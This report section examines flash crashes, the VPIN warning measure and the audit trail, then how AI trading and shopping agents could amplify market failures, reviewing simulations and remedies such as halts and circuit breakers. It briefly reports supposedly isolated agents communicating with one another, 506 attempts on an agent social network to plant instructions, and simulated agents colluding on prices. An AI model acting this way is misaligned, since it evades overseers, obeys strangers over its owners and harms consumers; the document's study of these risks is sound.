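A record that arrives two days later is too late to help anyone stop a crash in progress. The steepest part of the E-mini's fall in 2010 lasted less than five minutes, so a useful warning would have had to come within seconds of its start, or before it. That would require faster data, such as the prices and volumes that exchanges publish as trades happen. These data may show that trading has become dangerously one-sided, though no one can use them to follow an order from firm to firm.

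The best-known attempt at such a warning is VPIN (volume-synchronised probability of informed trading). *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2011) applies it to the flash crash. Firms that post offers to buy and sell lose money if the people they trade with know something they don't. If nearly everyone is selling, these firms accumulate contracts that are losing value, and eventually they withdraw. VPIN is meant to measure how close they are to withdrawing.

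The 2012 version, in the same three researchers' *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High-frequency World*, divides trading into "buckets" of equal volume, each a fiftieth of an average day's. It then estimates how much of each bucket came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers, judging by the price. If the price hasn't changed, the split is half and half. If it has fallen by one standard deviation, meaning a typical amount for that market, the method counts about 16% of the volume as buying and 84% as selling. The formula is

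VPIN = (sum of |buying − selling| over the last *n* buckets) / (*n* × bucket size)

with *n* usually 50. This invented example uses four buckets of 1,000 contracts and treats each bucket as a single price change. The real method splits the trading into shorter intervals first.

| Bucket | Price change, in standard deviations | Buying | Selling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
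| 2 | −0.5 | 309 | 691 | 382 |
| 3 | −1 | 159 | 841 | 682 |
| 4 | −2 | 23 | 977 | 954 |

The differences add up to 2,018, so VPIN is 2,018/4,000, or about 0.50. If the price falls by another two standard deviations in the next bucket, that bucket replaces the first one and VPIN rises to 0.74.

Because the measure counts in volume, it updates faster when trading is busy. In a market that trades 2.5 million contracts a day, a bucket holds 50,000. A bucket would take about 11 minutes to fill at the usual pace for the time of day when the E-mini crashed, but only about 13 seconds at the pace of the last 14 seconds before the trading pause.

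Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN rose in the hours and days before the crash and reached its highest level on record shortly before it. They suggested a contract whose value would follow VPIN, so that firms could insure against one-sided trading and stay in the market.

### The dispute over VPIN

Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN and found that it peaked after the crash, not before. It also predicted short-term volatility poorly, they found, and most of its apparent predictive power came from a mechanical link with the amount of trading.

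The method of splitting buying from selling can also be inaccurate. In the third bucket above, the price fell by one standard deviation, so the method assumed 841 contracts of selling. The exchange's records might show that sellers started trades in only 550 contracts and buyers in the other 450, which would make the true difference 100, not 682. A measure calculated from price changes will also be high whenever prices have just moved a lot. Because volatile markets tend to stay volatile for a while, such a measure can seem to predict volatility without containing any new information. In a 2015 paper, Andersen and Bondarenko calculated VPIN from more accurate data on who had started each trade, and it behaved in the opposite way to the original.

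Easley and colleagues replied that critics had misapplied their measure, which was meant to capture the risk to firms that post offers, not volatility in general. They have also argued that knowing who started a trade doesn't reveal who wanted to sell. On 6 May, for example, many of the fund's limit orders would have waited for a buyer to accept them. The exchange would record these trades as started by buyers, even though they were part of the day's largest sale.

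That is a good defence of the estimation method, but it doesn't answer the objection about timing. If the setup of the calculation determines whether the peak comes before or after the crash, a regulator watching that day would not have known which version to trust.

False alarms would be another difficulty. With 50 buckets a day and 250 trading days, VPIN produces 12,500 readings a year, so an alarm set for the highest 1% would respond to 125 of them. These would cluster on fewer days because neighbouring readings share most of their data, but a crash like the one in 2010 doesn't happen every year. A public alarm might also cause the shortage of buyers it was meant to predict, if firms all withdrew their offers when it sounded.

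### What investigators have done with the audit trail

The audit trail has been more useful for explaining events than VPIN has been for predicting them. SEC staff used it for their 2021 report on GameStop, a video game retailer whose share price had soared that January. The staff found that investors who had bet against the company accounted for only a small part of the buying as they bought shares back, and that the price stayed high after they had finished. Many people had believed that these investors' rush to buy was driving up the price. The staff needed trading data from many brokers to reach their conclusion.

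The SEC also credited the audit trail with helping to uncover a $47 million front-running scheme, which it charged in December 2022. An employee of a large asset manager had tipped off an outside trader about the firm's coming orders. That same month, the SEC used the data to estimate that small investors lose about $1.5 billion a year because their orders go to internalizers without open competition, though it withdrew the resulting proposal in 2025. Because the database includes cancelled orders, regulators also use it to investigate spoofing, which they can't detect from the blue sheets.

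The benefits are hard to weigh against the cost because regulators could have made some of these discoveries with older data, though more slowly. In April 2026, the SEC asked the public whether the system was necessary and whether other sources could replace parts of it.

If the crash of 6 May 2010 happened again, the biggest gap in the audit trail would be futures. The trail covers shares and options, so it would include Accenture's one-cent trades but not the fund's sale of 75,000 E-mini futures. Investigators would have to match it with the CFTC's separate records, and they still could not rerun the afternoon's trading with one program switched off.

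## How AI agents could repeat or change these failures

The two programs behind the $23 million textbook each did one multiplication a day and had no information about what textbooks cost. An agent built on a language model could recognise that no used textbook is worth $1.7 million, leave the price unchanged and alert its owner. The owner could also tell it in plain English to ask before pricing anything above $500.

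How much this would have helped depends on when the agent became suspicious. If bordeebook's copy started at $135, it cost $171 a day later and $217 the day after that, and neither price looks absurd. An agent that refused to go above $1,000 would have ended the spiral on the ninth day, about a month before Eisen's lab saw the price. A fixed price ceiling would have done the same for less money, but somebody has to think of setting one beforehand. An agent may also catch problems that nobody anticipated.

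Wang and Saxena tested this kind of judgement with the false April 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House. They gave three language models 300 shares each and showed them the tweet with Barack Obama's name replaced by "the President". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna almost always kept its shares, usually on the grounds that the report needed confirmation. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 99% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in 96%. With Obama's name restored, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. Those answers apparently relied on information about the old hoax, which wouldn't help Gemini with a new one.

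Language models are also slow. One published design for trading agents takes about four minutes per decision, so it would have made only one or two during the steepest part of the E-mini's fall in 2010.

Fixed rules are also easier to study. A few days of prices revealed both booksellers' rules, but an agent's next move can depend on its instructions, its notes and everything it has read during the task.

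Even an agent's owner may not foresee what it will do with an instruction. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose agents share a daily allowance of calls to an outside service. Each agent makes as many calls as help its own task, so the allowance runs out early and all the agents stall. Reid and colleagues also describe a simulation in which language models managed fisheries and other renewable resources. In most rounds the models quickly used up the resource, although they could have chosen a sustainable strategy.

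### Many agents, few models

Hammond and colleagues warn that a few frontier models may end up making decisions for a vast number of seemingly diverse agents. In an invented example, 1,000 agents each have a 5% chance of wrongly selling their shares on any given day. If their mistakes are independent, about 50 agents sell each day, and nearly always between 30 and 70. If all 1,000 share a model and make exactly the same mistakes, they all sell on one day in 20 and none sell on the other days. The average is the same, but on the day they all sell, about 20 times as many shares need buyers as on a typical day with independent mistakes.

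Real agents fall between these extremes, because agents that share a model can still have different instructions, data and holdings. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, and another in which more capable models acted more alike. Firms can't easily check for this problem because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a firm can't see which model another firm's agent uses unless the two have agreed to disclose it.

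### When every buyer picks the cheapest seller

Agents can also cause trouble together without any of them making a mistake. Reid and colleagues describe a market such as insurance or household energy, with a few large sellers and many customers whose agents shop around for them. One seller cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it. The seller raises its price in response to the surge in demand, so the agents all move to the next seller, which then does the same.

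Here is a version with invented numbers. Two energy suppliers, A and B, serve 1,000 households. Extra customers force a supplier to buy more expensive power, so each month it charges every household

price = $80 + $0.04 × number of customers

With 500 customers each, both suppliers would charge $100. At the start A has 520 customers and charges $100.80, while B has 480 and charges $99.20. At the beginning of each month, the agents look at last month's prices and switch to the cheaper supplier. The table shows A's price if all the agents at the more expensive supplier switch at once, and if only some of them do:

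| Month | All switch | Half switch | A tenth switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100.80 | $100.80 | $100.80 |
| 1 | $80.00 | $90.40 | $98.72 |
| 2 | $120.00 | $105.20 | $100.84 |
| 3 | $80.00 | $92.60 | $98.76 |

When all the agents switch, A has no customers in the first month, when its price is $80, and all 1,000 in the second. Every household pays $120 every month, even though its agent always picks the supplier that was cheaper the month before.

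The swings settle at about $7 above and below $100 if half of the agents switch, and at about $1 if a tenth do. They never quite disappear, because even a gap of one cent makes some agents move.

Many people today wouldn't switch supplier to save $1.60 a month, and their inertia steadies the market. Agents could remove it, since comparing prices and filling in forms takes them almost no effort. An owner can restore some of it by telling the agent to ignore savings below $5, and in this example nobody would then have switched.

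Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, so that sellers, regulators and other agents have time to respond. But if every switch took effect a month later, the households would still move together, and the swings would be slower but just as large. A delay would help more if suppliers could announce a new price based on the switches already requested, and agents could then cancel their requests.

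A clever agent might notice the pattern and stay with its supplier when the others switch, paying about $80 instead of $120. But if all 1,000 agents run on the same model and reason the same way, they all stay, and the crowd is as large as before. They would do better if each chose a supplier at random, because about half would then go to each one and everybody would pay about $100.

### Cycles and chaos among learners

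The households' agents follow a fixed rule. Agents that learn from one another's behaviour can change their strategies as well as their actions, and Hammond and colleagues list several ways this can go wrong.

A single program that uses Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from Calvano's pricing experiment, is guaranteed to find its best strategy under modest conditions if nothing else in its surroundings is learning. That guarantee doesn't hold for several learners whose interests partly conflict. They may instead cycle forever, each adjusting to the others' changes.

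For example, suppose a famous brand and a copycat each advertise on one of two websites. The copycat wants to appear beside the brand, and the brand wants to avoid the copycat. Each day, both agents pick the site that would have been best the day before, so the copycat's agent picks the site the brand used and the brand's agent picks the site the copycat did not use. If both start on site 1, the brand moves to site 2 on the second day and the copycat follows on the third. The brand returns to site 1 on the fourth day, the copycat follows on the fifth, and the cycle starts again.

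A cycle may be harmless in itself but still break a system that relies on stable behaviour. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which automated bidders in such auctions never settled on this strategy because they kept adapting to each other.

Chaos is harder to plan for because tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the outcome. If a difference of one cent doubles every round, it exceeds $10 after ten rounds and $10,000 after twenty. Even a test that matches the real market almost perfectly may therefore predict only the first few rounds. In theoretical studies of learning programs, chaos can become the norm as the number of programs grows.

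Most of this work uses small, abstract games and simple learning methods. It is unclear how far the results apply to language-model agents, which often adapt by reading a record of recent events, without retraining. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no examples of chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems.

### A crash with 400 trading agents

Wang and Saxena came closer to a realistic test by simulating a crash like the 2010 one with language-model agents among the traders. They first gave the three models 108 market situations, three times each, and recorded whether they bought, sold or waited. They then simulated one hour of trading in a share worth $100. A large seller, with no intent to manipulate the market, sold 220,000 shares in five minutes. Other traders bought whenever the price was below $100. Each AI agent held 300 shares and decided every four minutes whether to buy,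 sell or wait, using the probabilities measured for its model.

Without any AI agents, the price fell by 9.2% and recovered within minutes. These are the average results with 400 agents:

| Agents' model | How often they decide | Deepest fall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | every 4 minutes | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | every 4 minutes | 10.8% |
| All three models mixed | every 4 minutes | 12.8% |
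| DeepSeek V4 Flash | every 4 minutes | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | anywhere from 1 to 10 minutes | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | every minute | 35.9% |

The DeepSeek agents almost doubled the fall, although together they held only 120,000 shares, a little over half of what the large seller sold. They tended to sell after a steep fall if their shares had already lost money. Each sale lowered the price and pushed more agents toward selling, much as stop-loss orders do. The investors who owned these agents were left 6.9% worse off than if they had kept their shares.

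Luna made no difference because it didn't trade on price changes alone. Gemini bought some of the dips but sometimes sold. Faster decisions made the crash much worse because the agents sold again before other traders had absorbed the first sales. When the agents decided at different intervals, their sales were spread out and the fall was smaller, as with the energy customers.

Giving agents different personalities had mixed effects. Wang and Saxena told agents to act as different types of investor, such as buy-and-hold savers, value investors and day traders. This reduced the price fall with DeepSeek from 17.3% to 14.1%. But it increased the fall with Luna from 9.2% to 12.7%, because the agents told to follow trends now sold as the price dropped.

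Hammond and colleagues warn of phase transitions, in which a small change to a system suddenly changes its overall behaviour. Adding agents to a market can have this effect. In the simulation, a smaller sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6% on its own. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the same sale caused a fall of at least 5% in 32% of runs, and with 300 agents it did so in 94%. A regulator who had seen the market work acceptably with 150 agents would have had little warning of these falls.

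The exact percentages depend on the simulated market. Doubling the number of traders who buy below $100 roughly halved both the original fall and the agents' addition to it. The agents were also simplified versions that could not look up news or consult a colleague, and they all owned the same share. Robinhood, a US broker, reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026, but their holdings are presumably spread over many shares. The finding that the agents deepened the crash is more reliable than the percentages, because the DeepSeek agents did so in all 15 variations that the researchers tried.

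A developer testing one DeepSeek agent on recorded prices would have seen only that it cut its losses in a falling market, as many investors would want it to.

### Markets that mix models

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, looked at what happens when agents with different models trade together. They repeated a classic experiment with human volunteers, in which six participants forecast the price of an asset for 50 rounds and earn more for accurate forecasts. The forecasts also determine the price:

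price = (average forecast for the next round + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, which is the asset's true value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.1, so a wrong forecast nearly comes true. If the price is 100 and everyone expects it to rise by another 10%, their forecasts of 110 produce a price of 107.6, which seems to confirm the trend.

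The researchers tested 15 models from five developers. In markets with six copies of the same model, the price sometimes stayed near 60 and sometimes formed a bubble, defined as a price above 300 for at least three rounds in a row. Markets with a mixture of models were less predictable, and the same mixture could stay stable in one run and produce repeated bubbles in the next. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents used models that had produced them in single-model markets.

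The most advanced models kept their forecasts close to the true value in markets with copies of themselves, but began to follow trends when the other agents did. Following trends made their forecasts more accurate and earned them more, although it could also make prices more volatile. A developer who had tested such a model only against its own copies would have thought that it stabilized prices. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to an interaction failure as the four tests define it.

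Experiments with shops had similar results. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, four sellers each used a low-cost model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, set to minimum reasoning. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 rounds. When all four sellers used OpenAI's model, prices never settled and drifted above what a monopolist would charge. Two sellers with that model were usually enough to keep prices from settling, whereas mixtures of the other three models settled as reliably as any one of them alone. Collusion depended on which models were in the market, and mixing models did not in itself reduce it.

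Prices can also collapse. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a market in which five firms sold the same product to 50 consumers for 365 days. When Gemini 3 Flash ran all five, they undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and 87% of the firms went bankrupt. The survivors then charged an average of 3.4 times their cost. Markets run by GPT-5.4 had a similar outcome, with 67% of firms bankrupt, but those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed stable. Adding firms designed to keep prices steady helped in some versions of the market, but in this one even three were not enough to stabilize the Gemini and GPT markets.

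AI agents can also respond badly to the design of a marketplace. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses such as restaurants. Each customer's agent searched for a suitable business, exchanged messages, received offers and paid. When the search tool returned the three best matches, the best models came close to the ideal result for customers.

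But all the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good offer. If real shopping agents behaved this way, sellers would have a strong reason to compete on speed, as high-frequency traders do. Customers also did worse with more choice. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, their total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers tested each model in a separate market, so the results are little evidence of what would happen in markets that mix models, and newer models may choose better.

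In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post offers, much as on a stock exchange. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that prices in these auctions moved towards the competitive level less reliably when the traders were language models than when they were people. A market design that works well for people may therefore need testing again before agents use it.

### Speculators that learn to plan

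Some AI traders may discover profitable strategies that destabilise a market. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes experiments that Goldstein ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, in which simulated speculators learned to trade by trial and error. The speculators were not language models.

In the simpler version, the speculators often learned to trade less aggressively on what they knew, which raised their joint profits but reduced the market's liquidity. In the newer version, they could also plan for how today's trades would affect tomorrow's market, and they traded alongside investors who buy when prices rise and sell when prices fall.

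The planning speculators learned to exploit these trend followers without exchanging any messages. In a hypothetical example, good news raises a share's true value from $100 to $105. The speculators all buy, and the price goes to $108. Trend followers see the rise and push it to $112. The speculators then sell, and the price drops back to $105, leaving the trend followers with a loss.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains why this kind of cooperation should be hard to sustain. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others. If no bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing a speculator who doesn't cooperate. The programs still learned to cooperate when there was enough trend-following in the market, and they made prices considerably more fragile.

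Goldstein argues that such results should carry over to real markets because these algorithms, unlike human volunteers, can't distinguish an experiment from real trading. But even if the algorithms behave the same way, the real market may differ from the simulated one. The algorithms were also trained together, so their cooperation could break down outside training, as it did with pricing programs.

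### Incidents among deployed agents

There is much less evidence from real use. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another, but they all came from one developer.

Agents with many owners already meet on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Reid and colleagues, it had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. Another team counted 506 attempts within 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow. These attempts fail the second of the four tests because they were deliberate attacks, and an agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions is not working as its maker intended.

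The main accounts of the risk contain no documented case of different developers' agents causing large harm by reacting to one another. When Reid and colleagues discuss how agents could destabilise a market, they use hypothetical examples and the flash crash of 2010, which did not involve language models.

Such harm could also go unnoticed. Each company keeps records of its own agents, and Reid and colleagues note that these records aren't linked across companies unless someone builds a system to link them. In 2010, investigators could see that share prices had collapsed, and they could demand every firm's records. If shopping agents made insurance premiums swing by 10% a month, each insurer would see only its own customers joining and leaving.

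## Which remedies carry over to AI agents from different developers

Exchanges and regulators could introduce their remedies because the stock market already had five things:

- a number to watch, such as how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous close
- a body with the power to stop everybody
- known participants, who reach the exchange through a registered broker
- transactions that an exchange can cancel
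- an orderly way to restart, through auctions

AI agents that interact elsewhere may have none of these. Suppose thousands of agents are booking hotel rooms for a big football match. Each books several rooms as a precaution and cancels the more expensive ones when prices change. The cancellations change prices again, which leads to more bookings and cancellations. The rooms are on hundreds of websites, so no single number shows the problem. Nobody can order all the agents to stop, hotels often can't tell an agent from a person, and a family that has lost its room may not get it back.

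How much carries over depends on who governs the agents. The table shows how five market remedies would fare in the three settings that Reid and colleagues distinguish:

| Remedy | One organisation | Several under agreed rules | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Can stop all its agents | Operator can halt its own platform | Nobody can stop everyone |
| Limits on each participant | Easy to set and enforce | Can be a condition of joining | Owners can limit their own agents, and websites can limit accounts |
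| Cancellation | Works for internal changes | Works if the platform holds payments back | Depends on each seller or bank |
| Shared record | One log, though piecing it together takes work | Needs common labels | Separate, unconnected logs |
| Joint testing | Can test all agents together | Possible in a shared simulation | Only against stand-ins |

A company can leave the first setting without deciding to. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may build an agent to deal with human customers and believe it controls the whole system. Once a customer sends their own agent, the company is dealing with a program it doesn't control.

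### Stopping the agents

An organisation that runs all the agents can cut off their access to the model or their tools. OpenAI, for example, said in November 2026 that it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The steepest part of the E-mini's fall in 2010 lasted less than five minutes, so a halt that fast would have been useful if somebody had noticed the fall and ordered it immediately.

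A model developer could in principle also stop other companies' agents that run on its model, by refusing their requests. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites figures that give one company 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and three companies 88% of business spending on model access in late 2025. A handful of developers could therefore stop a large share of all agents. But they would stop a hospital's scheduling agents along with the hotel-booking agents, and agents that use downloaded models would keep running.

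The operator of a shared platform can halt its own site, and the rules can set in advance who decides on a halt and how activity restarts. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes keeping agents in controlled markets with circuit breakers, because many agents working together could gain abilities that none of them has alone. Possible triggers include volatile prices, a sudden rise in transactions between agents, and one group of agents taking up an unusual share of some resource.

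The market responds in tiers. It first raises the cost of transactions or limits how often the fastest agents can act, and it can restrict these measures to one part of the market. As a last resort, it pauses all non-essential activity. The system sends the problem to reviewers and resumes full operation once they have classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

A mild response can be enough if it brings the loop gain below 1. Suppose every 100 cancellations on a hotel site lead to 120 more, a loop gain of 1.2. If a small cancellation fee makes agents drop a quarter of those 120, every 100 cancellations lead to only 90 more, and the wave dies out without a halt.

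Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, written for future networks of agents, assumes a market separated from the open internet, with an operator that can slow any agent in it. They acknowledge that this separation limits the agents' usefulness, which comes largely from their effects on the outside world.

The open internet has no operator who could halt agents across platforms, but each website can turn agents away. Some financial institutions already restrict other companies' agents from accessing customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). However, if a hotel site blocks 10,000 agents because of a suspicious pattern that turns out to be harmless, it is legally unclear who should compensate the people who missed out on a room.

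The mandatory delays that Reid and colleagues suggest work without a central body or an alarm. If a site waits ten minutes before confirming each agent's booking, its staff always have ten minutes to stop a wave of bookings. But everyone has to wait, including on the many days when nothing is wrong.

### Limits, refunds, records and rehearsals

Limits on each participant are the easiest remedy to carry over, because an owner can set them without knowing anything about other people's agents. An owner can tell a booking agent to hold at most two rooms at a time and make at most five changes a day. The hotel wave would be much smaller if most owners did this, but they have little reason to, since holding spare rooms is free.

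A website can impose the limit instead, but one person may run many agents. If the limit is two rooms per agent, somebody with 50 agents can hold 100 rooms. Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent, including those created by other agents, to have an unforgeable digital identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. A site could then set its limit per owner, much as the customer numbers in the US audit trail let regulators add up one person's trades at several brokers.

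They also propose that agents put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes tasks. An agent would lose its deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. This might deter fraud, but it would do little about interaction failures, in which every agent may have behaved properly. They also suggest a small tax on each transaction between agents, which fits the problem better because it doesn't require anyone to be at fault. However, the tax also discourages useful transactions.

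Cancelling transactions works as long as the results haven't spread. One organisation can restore a database from a backup, but it can't recall an email that a customer has read. A shared platform can hold payments for a day, which gives it time to reverse them. Even then, agents may have acted on the transaction elsewhere. If an agent books a hotel room and then a non-refundable flight, and the hotel site cancels the room, the agent's owner still has to pay for the flight. Traders faced the same difficulty in 2010 when an exchange cancelled only one of a pair of trades.

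Good records take effort even inside one organisation. Reid and colleagues point out that information about a task is often scattered across several agents, with no single record of what happened and why. Having agents pass on work in a fixed format can improve this. An insurer's agents might exchange a claim number, a date and an amount instead of a paragraph of text. The software can then check each message for missing items and log it at the same point every time.

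Organisations that share a platform would also need common labels, so that one company's record of sending a request can be matched to another's record of receiving it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a ledger in which each entry contains a code calculated from the entry before it. Changing an old entry would break the chain of codes, which would reveal the tampering, but the codes can't show whether an entry was true when it was written.

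Companies that share a platform could test their agents together in a simulation run by the platform's operator. Each company would see how its competitors' agents behave, and this kind of exposure has made trading firms reluctant to run joint tests. But the companies wouldn't have to reveal their agents' instructions, and they could start by rehearsing stops and restarts, as US exchanges do. On the open internet, a company can't make strangers take part, so it has to use stand-ins for their agents.

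### A simulation of automated wealth managers

Kohli tested several remedies on a simulated market in which AI agents manage many clients' savings. The agents followed fixed rules and were not language models, but Kohli used measurements from real models to set how closely the agents' opinions agreed. The market started from the daily returns of 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022, and the agents' own trades then moved the prices.

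Each agent formed an opinion about the shares, decided how much of each to hold, checked the risk and traded. Half of the agents had a volatility rule, which halved the client's holdings if prices began to swing twice as much as the client's target allowed. Three in ten had a loss rule, which halved the client's holdings once the client's savings had fallen more than 15% from their peak. Agents also reconsidered their opinions more often after big price moves, because that is when clients check their accounts.

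Kohli measured joint selling by how far the agents' trades pushed the whole market down over five days, and reported the fall that only 1% of five-day periods exceeded. That fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These falls were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those with older automated advisers, which used the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on different days for different clients.

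The selling did not run away, because in the model a sale four times as large moves the price only twice as far. Each extra dollar of selling therefore moves the price less than the one before, and the loop gain falls as the selling grows.

The next table shows how each remedy changed the five-day fall when agents managed 5% of the market:

| Measure | Change in the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equally large model providers | None |
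| More personal opinions for each client | +6% |
| Random noise in the agents' opinions | Up to +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Trades spread over ten days | −36% |
| A cap on agents' trading when it gets heavy | −35% |
| Different settings for each client's risk rules | −52% |
| Five-day trades, different settings and the cap together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients, while the heaviest noise cost them 2.26% a year, mostly because their agents traded so much. The combination also cut the fall by 59% to 70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions that Kohli tried.

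The more effective remedy depended on which risk rule the agents used. When all agents used the volatility rule, varying its settings cut the fall by 65%, while slower trading cut it by 19%. When all used the loss rule, slower trading cut the fall by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect.

### Why more model providers didn't help

It is surprising that ten providers were no safer than one dominant provider. Part of the reason is that different models tend to agree. Kohli estimates how many independent investors the agents' opinions amount to with the formula

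*N* = 1 / ((1 − *h*) × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) × *H*))

Here *h* is the share of an opinion that comes from the client's own circumstances, *ρ* is the share of the rest that all models have in common, and *H* measures how concentrated the providers are, from near 0 for many small ones to 1 for a single one. With *h* = 0.4, *ρ* = 0.48 and *H* = 0.66, which reflects chatbot use in September 2026, millions of agents count as only about two investors. If *H* were near 0, they would still count as 3.5.

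The more important reason is that the opinions were about individual shares. An agent acting on such an opinion buys one share and sells another, which moves money within the market. To push the whole market down, many agents have to sell shares and keep the cash, and the risk rules made them do that.

But this result depends on how Kohli built the simulation, which applied the same risk rules whichever provider an agent used. In Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, the tendency to sell after a loss came from the language model itself, and the fall was much smaller with GPT-5.6 Luna than with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The choice of model therefore matters when the model controls when to sell. In both simulations, it helped when agents didn't all act at the same moment.

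Having more providers did limit the damage from a fault in one of them. Kohli gave the agents of a single provider a falsely gloomy view of the market for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers.

Kohli also replayed real crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. With the three measures in place, they deepened it by about 2.5 points, though this figure is very uncertain. In the slower crash of 2008, the agents slightly raised the market's low, because they had sold early and were buying again before the market reached it.

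### A breaker that needs no client data

The cap on heavy trading worked as a circuit breaker. Once the agents' combined buying or selling reached 20% of a normal day's trading, it limited them to 10%. To apply the cap, somebody has to know the combined total, and competing firms don't want to show each other their clients' trades.

Firms can add up secret numbers without revealing them. In an invented example, three firms, A, B and C, want to know their clients' total net sales. Each pair of firms agrees on a secret random number, which one firm adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own. A and B agree on 90, A and C on 35, and B and C on 60.

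| Firm | True net sales | Calculation | Figure it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 + 90 − 35 | 95 |
| B | −10 | −10 − 90 + 60 | −40 |
| C | 25 | 25 + 35 − 60 | 0 |
| Total | 55 | | 55 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the total is right, but no figure a firm sends reveals its true sales. Kohli's version also adds random noise to the total so nobody can work out a single client's trade from it.

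With ten million clients, the breaker reduced the five-day fall by 41% with or without the noise. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise was large compared with the trades. It added 23.4 percentage points to the share of days on which the breaker restricted trading, and the breaker reduced the fall by only 24%.

The same totals could be used to calculate a risk index to monitor. Kohli built one by combining the size of the swings in agents' total trading with the market's volatility and an estimate of how far trades move prices. In 240 simulated markets, this index accounted for 56% of the variation in how severe later joint selling was, while provider concentration accounted for none of it.

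This approach suits a platform or an industry with agreed rules, because every large firm has to report and an organization has to collect the totals and apply the cap. The open internet has no list of who would have to report. A single firm could still vary its own clients' settings and slow down their trades.

The simulation has important gaps, which Kohli mostly acknowledges. It leaves out bargain hunters who anticipate the agents' sales, and they could soften the falls or make them worse. It also moves in daily steps, so it is evidence about selling that builds up over days, not about a crash that is over in minutes.

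### The arithmetic of false alarms

A circuit breaker is only useful if it rarely triggers by mistake. A monitor that checks a platform every minute makes 1,440 checks a day. If it wrongly detects a crisis once in 10,000 checks, it halts the platform about once a week. Fifty such platforms would have about seven false halts a day in total.

The problem gets worse if the platforms agree to halt together whenever one of them does. Each would then halt seven times a day, for a total of almost two hours if a halt lasts 15 minutes. With one real crisis a year, there would be about 2,600 false halts for every justified one, so staff would soon stop taking them seriously.

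The platforms would have fewer false halts if they stopped together only when at least three of the 50 monitors raised the alarm in the same minute. If the monitors' errors are independent, this would happen by chance about once a century. But a football final or a big sale can look like a crisis to many monitors at once, so false halts would be more frequent than that. A real crisis confined to one or two platforms would no longer trigger a joint halt.

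Another way to reduce false halts is to wait for a second bad reading. If errors were independent, one platform would almost never have two in a row, but an evening of unusually heavy traffic can produce bad readings for hours. If half of all false readings recur a minute later, waiting only halves the number of false halts, and it delays every justified halt by a minute.

The tiered response of Tomašev and colleagues makes mistakes less harmful, because a false alarm that adds a small fee to cancellations for ten minutes does far less damage than one that stops all bookings. But even mild measures can be a burden if they are in force too often. In Kohli's simulation, the tightest cap reduced the fall by 59%, but it restricted agents on 54% of days. The standard cap restricted them on 15% of days by itself, but on less than 1% when the causes of joint action were also addressed by having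 agents trade more slowly and with different risk settings.

### Where a halt can backfire

When one venue stops, its customers may go to another. In 2010, some orders moved from the slowed New York Stock Exchange to exchanges with fewer buyers. Agents could move even faster, since they can try another website in seconds. If a hotel site with 60% of all bookings halts and the agents using it all go to a rival with the other 40%, the rival will have two and a half times its usual traffic and may go down too.

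Common triggers would solve this, as they did for US shares, but competitors would have to agree on them. Platforms that slow agents down instead of stopping them give the agents less reason to leave. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so agents that run them may lose business to agents that don't. The same could happen to a careful platform, unless customers will pay more for certified safety, as the researchers hope.

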